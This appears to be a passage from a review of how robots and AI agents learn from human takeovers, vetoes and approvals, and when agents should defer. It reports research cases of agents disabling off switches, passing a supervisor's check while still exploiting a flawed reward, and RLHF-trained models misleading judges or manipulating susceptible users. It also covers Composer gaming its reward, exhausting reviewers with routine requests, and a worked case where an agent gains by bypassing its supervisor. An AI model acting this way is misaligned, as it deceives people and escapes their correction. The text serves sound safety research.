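Training only on the takeovers also wastes a lot of data. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) introduced intervention-weighted regression, which trains the robot on both the corrections and its own actions when nobody intervened, but weights the two differently. Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps, 500 of them corrections. If the corrections together get the same weight as the other 9,500 steps combined, each correction counts 19 times as much as an ordinary step. This helps the robot learn from the difficult moments, but it also multiplies the effect of any bad correction.

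### Treating a takeover as a penalty

People can often see that something is wrong more easily than they can fix it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has done the right thing, but a car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment. It would be better for the car to learn to avoid getting so close to a collision.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a score called a reward. The agent gets −1 for the step just before a person takes over and 0 for every other step, so it scores higher by avoiding situations in which people take over. It does not have to copy what the person does next, so it can become better at the task than its supervisor.

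Luo and colleagues first tested RLIF with simulated supervisors, some of which were very poor at the task. The table shows results for the least skilled supervisor in each task. A score of 100 matches a reference expert.

| Simulated task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers in response to poor actions | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
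| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Agents trained with RLIF did far better than their supervisors when the supervisors took over in response to poor actions. Random takeovers generally worked much less well, so the timing carried information. But these supervisors were unusually good at judging when to take over. In a typical setting, they took over 95% of the time when their own action would have been clearly better, and 5% of the time otherwise.

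In the earlier notation, the average penalty is h for a bad action and f for an acceptable one, so how much the agent can learn depends on the difference between h and f. That difference is 90 percentage points for the simulated supervisors, but only 15 for the inattentive supervisor in the earlier example. If h and f are equal, the agent can't use the penalty to tell which actions are bad. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) likewise reports that RLIF works well when interventions are highly informative but gets worse as the signal weakens. It also shows that many ways of behaving may avoid interventions, including some that do the task poorly. For example, a robot that never moved might never need stopping.

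RLIF also worked with a real person supervising a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven.

Real people don't intervene quite as RLIF assumes. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in 24 training runs. The robot's action just before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. People tended to step in when the robot had made no progress for a while or had lost ground.

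Penalising the last action before a takeover would then often penalise an action that was no worse than usual. RLIF can still work because reinforcement learning spreads the penalty back to the earlier actions that led to the takeover, making the robot less likely to repeat them. But the robot may need more examples to learn which action started the problem.

### Combining corrections with practice

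An agent can learn more from corrections if it also gets feedback on whether it completed the task. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed HIL-SERL, a system that uses both kinds of feedback. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, and a separate program learns to recognise success from camera images. The robot then practises by trial and error, earning a reward when it succeeds, and the person takes over when the robot gets stuck or makes a mistake.

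HIL-SERL learned ten tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a computer, from both corrections and practice, and succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each. Robots trained using HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections succeeded 54% of the time on average. HIL-SERL also used a success signal, which HG-DAgger doesn't, so the gap shows the value of practising with a reward rather than of corrections.

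To test whether corrections mattered, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained HIL-SERL with 200 demonstrations of a person doing the task properly but no corrections. Success fell from 100% to 48% for inserting memory cards and to zero for assembling part of a car dashboard. The many extra demonstrations therefore did not make up for the lack of help with the robot's own mistakes.

During training, the share of time under human control fell to zero, partly because the operators deliberately intervened less as the robot improved. The later tests are better evidence of improvement than the falling intervention rate.

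The HIL-SERL paper advises against long takeovers in which the person finishes the task, especially early in training. If a robot fumbles and a person then completes the job, reinforcement learning may give some of the credit to the fumbling. Q-OIL, by Teegavarapu and colleagues, addresses a similar problem. It gives a bonus for the person's actions during a takeover, which encourages the robot to try them, but stops the bonus from spreading back to the actions that made the takeover necessary. The paper reports success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods.

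*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence used corrections to train a much larger model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A second model estimates how much longer the robot will need to finish the task. The system labels an action good if it leads to enough progress compared with that estimate, and bad otherwise. It always labels human corrections good. The first model trains on both good and bad actions, with their labels, and during use the system prompts it for good ones.

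The company collected 600 unassisted attempts at assembling cardboard boxes and 360 attempts with corrections in each of two rounds. Boxes completed per hour fell at first, but after the second round reached twice the starting level. The experiment did not include a version without corrections, so we can't tell how much of the improvement the corrections caused.

In other tasks, the robot improved without corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, it folded about 50% more items per hour. In a stricter test, it had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and it succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

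Amin and colleagues argue that corrections are mainly useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. Taking over is disruptive, even experts do it inconsistently, and it does little to improve things like speed. Their argument seems right for tasks such as folding laundry, where a failed attempt wastes a few minutes, but practising without help is much less acceptable for a self-driving car that could hit a cyclist.

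### What silence teaches

For every action that a supervisor stops, there are usually many that they let pass. These methods treat the unstopped actions very differently:

| Method | What the agent learns from a takeover | What it learns when nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | To copy the person | Nothing |
| Intervention-weighted regression | To copy the person | To repeat its own action, with a different weight |
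| RLIF | To avoid what led to the takeover | That the action carries no penalty |
| HIL-SERL | To use the correction if it helps to earn the reward | Whatever the success or failure of the task implies |
| π∗0.6 | To treat the correction as good | To treat the action as good or bad, depending on progress |

Treating silence as approval is reasonable if the supervisor would have stopped most bad actions. The earlier formula shows how reasonable. Among the actions that nobody vetoes, the share that are bad is:

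e·(1 − h) / (1 − V)

In the earlier example, both supervisors vetoed about 3% of actions. Only about 0.3% of the actions the careful supervisor let through were bad, so the lack of a veto was strong evidence that an action was acceptable. For the inattentive supervisor, the figure was 17.5%, only slightly below the 20% before review, so the developers could learn almost nothing from the lack of a veto.

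If a supervisor misses errors at random, good examples of each kind of action may outweigh the false approvals. False approvals are more harmful when the supervisor never notices a particular error, because every example of it then counts as approved and collecting more data won't help. Explicit approval has the same weakness if people click yes without reading, as most testers did with the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment.

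One solution is to estimate how likely the person was to intervene. *MILE* (2025) models when people step in, and uses this to infer the right action from both interventions and their absence. In a test on a real robot, it needed only three recorded interventions in each of six rounds. How well this approach works depends on the model of the person, which would have to change if the person became tired or started to trust the robot more.

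The kind of intervention can be informative too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it. They presumably thought stopping it was better than correcting it, and a robot that records shutdowns and corrections alike as "intervention" would miss this.

A system can also treat silence as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system for training code-completion models, in which a programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab. If they don't press it within 10 seconds, or if they make another edit, the system records a rejection. This is usually sensible, since a suggestion does nothing until someone accepts it. But if a programmer stops to answer the phone, the system will record a rejection even if the suggestion was good.

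### How often, and when, should people intervene?

Frequent interventions provide more corrections, but they can keep the agent from reaching the situations it most needs to learn about. If a driving instructor grabs the wheel whenever a car drifts by 10 centimetres, the car may never learn to recover from a drift of a metre. At the extreme, the person does the whole task, and the method becomes behavioural cloning.

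When people rarely intervene, a system has few corrections to learn from. Kelly and colleagues collected fewer human actions in HG-DAgger's last round because the car had learned to avoid most of the dangerous situations. Having less data makes any remaining faults harder to fix. Waymo's 174 disengagements in 3.3 million test miles in 2025 might include only one or two examples of a particular mistake, which is partly why it helps to replay and vary those disengagements in a simulator.

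Giving rare corrections more weight is risky because a single needless takeover could then noticeably change how the agent behaves. If 10 of 10,000 steps are corrections, and together they count as much as all the other steps, each correction counts 999 times as much as an ordinary step.

Many researchers help the agent often at first and then less. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions significantly affected how well robots learned. In its procedure, operators complete the task for the robot in the first three to five attempts, then let it explore until time runs out, even if it goes badly wrong. If it fails five times in a row, they demonstrate the whole task once more. Luo, Xu and colleagues similarly found that robots improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robots explore.

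These practical rules don't establish an ideal rate of intervention. The procedure was meant to make comparisons between methods fair, and the HIL-SERL experiments tested the value of corrections only by leaving them out, not by varying how often people made them. To find the best rate, researchers could train identical robots for the same total practice time and tell supervisors to step in after small, medium or large errors. They would then have to test each robot without help, since frequent takeovers make an agent look more successful during training than it is. They should also count the human time. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) points out that methods such as HG-DAgger set no limit on how often people must intervene.

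Late interventions cause a different problem. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that leaves its path and heads for a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

A delay also makes it harder to identify the mistake. If a robot makes 10 decisions a second and the supervisor reacts after three seconds, any of about 30 decisions could have been the mistake. Penalising only the last one may miss the cause, and penalising all 30 would discourage many good actions.

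Zhu and colleagues found that agents generally learned less from delayed interventions than from prompt ones. Supervisors sometimes intervened late without meaning to, either because they didn't react in time or because they saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover. As an agent improves, people may trust it more and wait longer, so their corrections could become less informative as they become rarer.

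One solution is to have supervisors estimate afterwards how long they waited before intervening, and to use this when comparing stretches of driving. If a tolerant supervisor intervened in one stretch, while a stricter one let another pass, the first stretch was probably worse. From many such comparisons, the system learns a cost for each action and trains the agent to avoid high-cost ones. In simulated driving, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay. The estimates can be rough, but a supervisor who didn't notice the mistake until the last second may not know how late they were.

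### Learning from accepted and rejected code

Software companies can collect feedback on a much larger scale. Cursor Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

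In a simplified version of their method, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only if p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so the model learns to make suggestions only above that threshold. With rewards of 0.5 for an acceptance and −0.5 for a rejection, the threshold would be 50%. The company can therefore choose how often the model should risk a rejection by changing the rewards. The reward it actually uses also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether the model could go on to suggest edits elsewhere.

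The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. The new model therefore seems to have learned mainly when to make no suggestion. This is useful because bad suggestions are distracting, but it differs from learning to write better code.

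Like DAgger, this method needs data on what the current version of the agent does. After each update, Cursor has to release the new model and collect fresh responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million in that time, though it doesn't make a suggestion for every request. By comparison, Kelly and colleagues trained their car on at most 20,000 human actions.

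Cursor has since applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that can carry out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Cursor tests each new version before release to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.

In a comparison with real users, edits by the new version of Composer were 2.28% more likely to remain in the project, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. These gains are modest, and the new version was also 10.3% faster, which might explain some of the drop in dissatisfied replies.

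Checking whether edits remain in the project can reveal some of the silent rejections described earlier, in which users delete an agent's code without telling it. But code can also remain because nobody has read it. Training on user responses may therefore teach an agent to satisfy its supervisor rather than do the work correctly.

Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours between responses. They argue that this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because people will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. It should show more clearly whether the work was good, but if a user rejects the result of 500 actions, the rejection doesn't identify which action was the mistake, just as a late takeover doesn't show where a car first went wrong. A user who explains what is wrong, or keeps the good parts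 and deletes the rest, gives the developers much more to learn from.

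## Do agents learn to avoid mistakes or to avoid vetoes?

An agent trained on vetoes can lower its veto rate by making fewer mistakes, by making them harder to notice, or by avoiding situations in which someone could stop it. Which of these it learns depends on the learning algorithm, the supervisor, and which change is easiest to make.

### Agents that ignore interruptions

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so carrying boxes earns only 0.5 points on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from carrying boxes.

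*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses this example to introduce a property that would prevent the problem. An agent is safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. It therefore learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, both estimate the long-term value of each action in each situation. After every step, they update the estimate for the action just taken, using the reward and the value of what comes next:

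Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If we ignore it, Q-learning values going outside at 1, because carrying a box is still the best action there even if rain often prevents it. Sarsa averages the 1 point for carrying with the 0 for a shutdown and gets 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by making it use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

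The proof holds only in the limit of endless learning, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. If people always stopped the agent at the same point, it would never learn what lies beyond. The stop button therefore has to fail some of the time at first and become fully reliable only gradually. An unreliable stop button may be acceptable for a robot sorting boxes, but hardly for a car on a public road.

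Not every algorithm has the property, either. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, notes that policy gradient methods lack it in their standard form, though a simple change sometimes helps. These methods directly adjust a model to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Jackson and colleagues used a policy gradient method to train Cursor Tab.

A bigger limitation is that an agent can't both ignore an interruption and learn from it. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already chosen the right reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from the interruption. RLIF, described earlier, is based on the opposite assumption and uses interventions as the only reward. If a user stops a coding agent from deleting the wrong folder, the developers would presumably want future versions to avoid that mistake. As a compromise, they could investigate the veto and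 correct the reward themselves, rather than feed every veto straight into training.

### Agents that adapt to being overridden

Most theory in reinforcement learning assumes that the action an agent chooses is the one that happens. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) drops this assumption. Its model adds a rule that determines which action takes place, given the situation and the agent's whole strategy. The rule can represent a supervisor's override or a damaged motor.

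The researchers tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to reach a goal, and a supervisor may stop it on the way unless it first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky stands on the path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards many of the agent's moves differ from the ones it chose.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
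|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action the agent would have chosen | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many variations of a complete strategy and keep those that get the most reward. Like standard Sarsa, they take overrides into account, so they avoid the whisky but also disable the off switch. Q-learning's estimates leave out anything that replaces its chosen action, so it drinks the whisky and leaves the switch alone. Designers can get the right behaviour in both worlds by treating drunkenness as part of the environment, but only if they know in advance which overrides the agent should ignore.

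In a third test, the reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit, and a supervisor checked for this before letting the agent carry out the more valuable task. The Q-learning agent kept trying to exploit the flaw and the supervisor kept stopping it. The evolution strategy earned more reward by learning to pass the check and exploit the flaw anyway. Langlois and Everitt say the Q-learning agent is arguably preferable, because designers can see from its failures that the reward is wrong. Judged by veto rate, the evolution strategy would look better, since the supervisor almost never stopped it but stopped the Q-learning agent in most runs.

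### The off-switch game

An agent could also treat a veto as evidence that the action was bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and stopping is worth 0. If the agent defers to a perfect supervisor, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

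Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfect supervisor is never worse for an agent than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent is uncertain whether its action is good or bad. Deferring helps because the person's decision depends on the action's value. If the off switch were triggered at random, the agent would have no reason to defer.

Real supervisors miss things. If the supervisor passes every good action and catches a share h of the bad ones, deferring is worth:

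6 − 0.4 × (1 − h) × 20 = 8h − 2

| Catch rate h | Value of deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | Stop |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's planted-command test | about −0.9 | Stop |
| 25% | 0 | Stop or defer |
| 50% | 2 | Defer |
| 90% | 5.2 | Defer |
| 100% | 6 | Defer |

Asking for approval is better than doing nothing only if the supervisor catches more than 25% of bad actions. Below that, the supervisor approves too many actions that the agent should have abandoned.

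A poor supervisor has a more worrying effect on a confident agent. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.9, and the supervisor catches 13.6% of bad actions but also refuses 5% of good ones. Acting without asking is worth 7, while deferring is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 20, or about 6.8. An agent that maximised expected value would bypass the supervisor. In the earlier notation, if a good action gains G and a bad one loses L, deferring beats acting only when:

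e·h·L > (1 − e)·f·G

The left side is the harm that justified vetoes prevent, and the right side is the value that needless vetoes destroy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing a person is sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

Designers could make an agent defer more by making it less sure of what people want. But an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants chooses worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of options it has.

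### Objections to the model

The agent has to be uncertain about the right things. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a programming error gives the agent the wrong reward function one time in ten. In half of those cases, its preferred action loses 50 points, and it ignores an instruction to stop because it wrongly calculates that the action is good. The average loss is 2.5 points per game, more than the 2 points the person could gain at best. Hard-coding the agent to obey a stop makes the game worth playing again, unless the agent can avoid the situations in which the stop works. Carey argues for a stop that depends on one small, verified piece of software rather than on the agent's entire model of human preferences.

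The agent also has to understand the answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 because Alice can refuse a bad booking. If the assistant sometimes mistakes a yes for a no and vice versa, each percentage point of error lowers the value of asking by 0.41 points. The assistant therefore does better not to ask if its error rate is above about 1.2%, or if the delay or bother of asking takes away more than half a point. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* similarly finds that small changes to the assumptions can remove the agent's reason to defer, including the assumption that asking for human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff.

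Even a perfectly rational supervisor may not know enough to decide whether to veto an action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows which operating system version is running, and the assistant knows which version the code works on.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
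|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | +5 |

The four combinations of the assistant's code and the user's version are equally likely. If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user should approve only on the new version, for an average of 1 point. The assistant can average 1.75 points by running the old code immediately and asking only about the new code, so it does better by sometimes skipping the user, even though they both want the same result. But if the assistant tells the user which code it has, the user can approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2 points. Garber and colleagues show that an agent able to share everything it has observed can always defer without losing value. They also found that sharing only some of it can make the agent defer less, so a slightly more informative request isn't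 necessarily safer.

Other theorists doubt that any single score can make an agent accept correction reliably. *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents meeting some apparently harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent a shutdown, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking separate objectives in a strict order, so that no amount of reward for the task can outweigh the objectives that protect the off switch.

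All of this concerns idealised agents. Neth points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. The arithmetic still applies to whoever designs the approval process, because a supervisor who catches few mistakes adds little value whether or not the agent calculates that value. Experiments are needed to find out whether training teaches a model to get round such a supervisor.

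### When approval rises faster than correctness

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model predicts people will rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

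The researchers used two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew the correct results. They tried two rewards for the question-answering model, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' replies. The programming model's reward came from a few simple tests that stood in for human checks.

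After training, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The catch rates below cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they measure how convincing the wrong answers were.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
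| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Judges put in at least as much effort after training, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

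The supervision in this experiment was weak. The readers had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, and before training they were wrong about 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would be wrong half the time. Judges with more time might have noticed more of the errors. The models were also far less capable than today's, which could be better at both the tasks and persuasion. Wen and colleagues did not test how the result changes with more or less capable judges.

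Feedback may be more reliable when people give it after seeing the outcome. *RLHS* (2025) compared a shopping assistant trained on people's immediate reactions with one trained on feedback given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. In a study with human shoppers, the first assistant produced slightly higher initial satisfaction, but the second served the shoppers' actual needs better. A user approving a command is also reacting before seeing the outcome. Asking the user again after the command has run could improve the training data, though it would be too late to prevent any harm.

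An average can also hide gaming that affects only a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports on models trained with feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. At that rate, an auditor who checked conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users.

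### Gaming by a coding agent in everyday use

Cursor has had similar problems with its coding agent, Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions when the model learned to exploit the reward that Cursor derives from users' responses. In one, Cursor's data collection missed a certain kind of failure, so the model wasn't penalized for it and learned to fail that way on tasks it would probably have got wrong anyway. Cursor then began counting those failures as negative examples.

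On the other occasion, Composer started asking too many questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so a bad edit could lower its score but a question could not. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking users to clarify what they wanted. Some of these questions may have been useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking more, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

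A falling veto rate could look like progress even if the agent were making fewer edits that users accept. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 edits and users veto 20. After more training, it makes 40 edits, of which users veto 4, and asks questions instead of making the other 60. The veto rate falls from 20% to 10%, but accepted edits fall from 80 to 36.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with when the feedback comes from real users, because people trying to finish their work object to it. They treat each attempt at gaming as a bug report. Their argument is convincing for excessive questions, which users notice and find annoying, but much less so for code with a hidden fault. Wen and colleagues' judges were also real people, and people have no reason to object to a fault they don't notice.

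The problem remains when automatic tests replace human approval. Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on many artificial programming tasks scored by tests, and reports that this also led to unexpected reward hacking as the model became more capable.

### What nobody can see from the published figures

Companies' published veto rates can't show whether an agent's remaining mistakes have become harder to notice, and neither can the share of Composer's edits that stay in users' projects.

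Tests with planted errors don't measure how convincing a model's own mistakes are, which could change with every new version. In Anthropic's test, the researchers supplied the dangerous command, so the result measures only how carefully people read commands of that kind.

A company could measure this by adapting Wen and colleagues' method. It would give an agent tasks with known answers before and after training on user feedback, then have people judge both sets of results without knowing which was which. If people approved more of the wrong results after training, even on tasks that both versions got wrong, the agent would have become better at getting its mistakes approved. A company could run the same comparison on a driving system, using recorded scenes in which engineers had already established whether a takeover was necessary.

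The test tasks would have to resemble ordinary work closely. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real user's computer and behaves differently in the two. A model could therefore do well in the company's tests and still make well-hidden mistakes in use. The company would need the random audits of approved actions described earlier to find those mistakes.

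## When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent should ask for approval when the harm that the supervisor would probably prevent outweighs the interruption. This depends on the supervisor as well as the action. A request to someone who approves nearly everything takes up time and prevents little harm, so an agent with an inattentive supervisor should ask less often and rule out some actions without asking.

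### The break-even risk

Suppose an action has a chance p of being harmful, in which case it causes a loss L. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p·L. If it asks, it takes up some of the supervisor's time, at a cost c. The supervisor still lets through a share 1 − h of harmful actions, and also refuses a share f of harmless ones, each at a cost D in lost or delayed work. Asking is better when:

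p·L > c + p·(1 − h)·L + (1 − p)·f·D

Subtracting p·(1 − h)·L from both sides gives:

p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·D

The left side is the harm that the supervisor prevents, and the right side is the value of the supervisor's time that asking takes up. This is the condition from the off-switch game with a term added for the supervisor's time.

If the supervisor never refuses a harmless action, f is zero, and the agent should ask whenever p is above:

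p* = c / (h·L)

Suppose a harmful command would cost $10,000, and answering a request takes 50 cents' worth of a programmer's time. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of harmful commands early in a session. At that rate, a request is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.50 / (0.17 × 10,000), or about 1 in 3,400. After 50 or more requests, the testers caught 5%, which raises the threshold to 1 in 1,000. A command with a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm would therefore justify a request early in the session but not late in it.

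False refusals raise the threshold for asking. If the programmer refuses 2% of harmless commands and each refusal wastes $50 of work, the average cost of asking rises from $0.50 to about $1.50. If the programmer catches 17% of harmful commands, the threshold becomes about 1 in 1,100.

The formula compares asking with acting, but the agent can also drop the action. Suppose the command is worth $5 to the user if it turns out to be harmless, and f is zero again. The best choice then depends on the chance of harm as follows:

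| Catch rate | Act without asking | Ask | Drop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 1 in 2,000 | Never | Above 1 in 2,000 |
| 17% | Below 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 1,850 | Above 1 in 1,850 |
| 90% | Below 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 220 | Above 1 in 220 |

Asking is best across a wide range of risks when the supervisor is good. That range shrinks as the supervisor's catch rate falls, and it disappears below about 10%, which is the cost of asking divided by the value of the action ($0.50 / $5). An inattentive supervisor is therefore no reason to let an agent take bigger risks. At a catch rate of 5%, for example, the agent should drop a command with a 1 in 1,500 chance of harm, even though that risk is below the simple threshold for asking.

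In practice, p is the hardest quantity to estimate. To be 95% confident that a type of command does harm less than once in 3,400 uses, a company would need about 10,000 examples, none of them harmful. The formula is more useful for comparing policies than for calculating an exact setting.

### When more requests mean less attention

The catch rate also depends on the threshold, because a lower threshold produces more requests. Suppose a company sets the threshold at 1 in 3,400 on the assumption that its programmers catch 17% of harmful commands. If this produces a hundred requests a day, the catch rate might fall to 5%, and many of those requests would no longer be worth making. Raising the threshold to 1 in 1,000 would cut requests, but the programmers might then become more attentive, which would justify a lower threshold. The company has to find a threshold that produces the catch rate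 it assumed.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates the review of 125 coding-agent actions that its author labelled by hand. The simulated reviewer catches everything up to a certain number of requests. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that pass at that setting | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
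|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions passed so often partly because most of the test cases were deliberately difficult. In the same simulation, an attacker tried to tire the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a malicious one. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attacker had a 40% chance of success after 50 routine actions. When it sent 26%, the attacker made no progress until about 100 routine actions.

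Some evidence suggests that real reviewers become less demanding. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. But they may have learned when the agents' code was reliable, and a higher approval rate alone doesn't show that they missed more faults.

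A system can consider the supervisor's workload when deciding whether to ask. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated people whose accuracy rises as they warm up and falls as they tire. In one version, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and then falls towards 70%. The system learned by trial and error which cases to hand over, given how many the person had already handled and a limit on the total. It was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance. However, the simulated people did not recover during a session, so the system could not learn the value of giving someone a break.

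### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Chow's rule, from 1970, addresses a simpler version of this problem, in which a system can either classify something or decline to. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the system should answer only when it is more than 1 − c confident. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories and c = 0.2. The system answers "positive" if the probability of that category is above 80%, "negative" if it is below 20%, and declines in between. The rule matches the earlier formula when the loss there is 1 and the supervisor makes no mistakes.

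The rule needs accurate probabilities. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using the rule when a system has only estimated its confidence from data, as is usual. For example, if a system is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, it will answer many cases it should have declined.

Chow's rule also doesn't depend on who takes over. In learning to defer, the system compares its own chance of being right with the person's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that if only accuracy matters, the system should hand over a case when the person is at least as likely to be right. If a radiologist reads a certain kind of X-ray correctly 80% of the time, the system should hand over those X-rays on which it has a 70% chance of being right and keep those on which it has a 90% chance.

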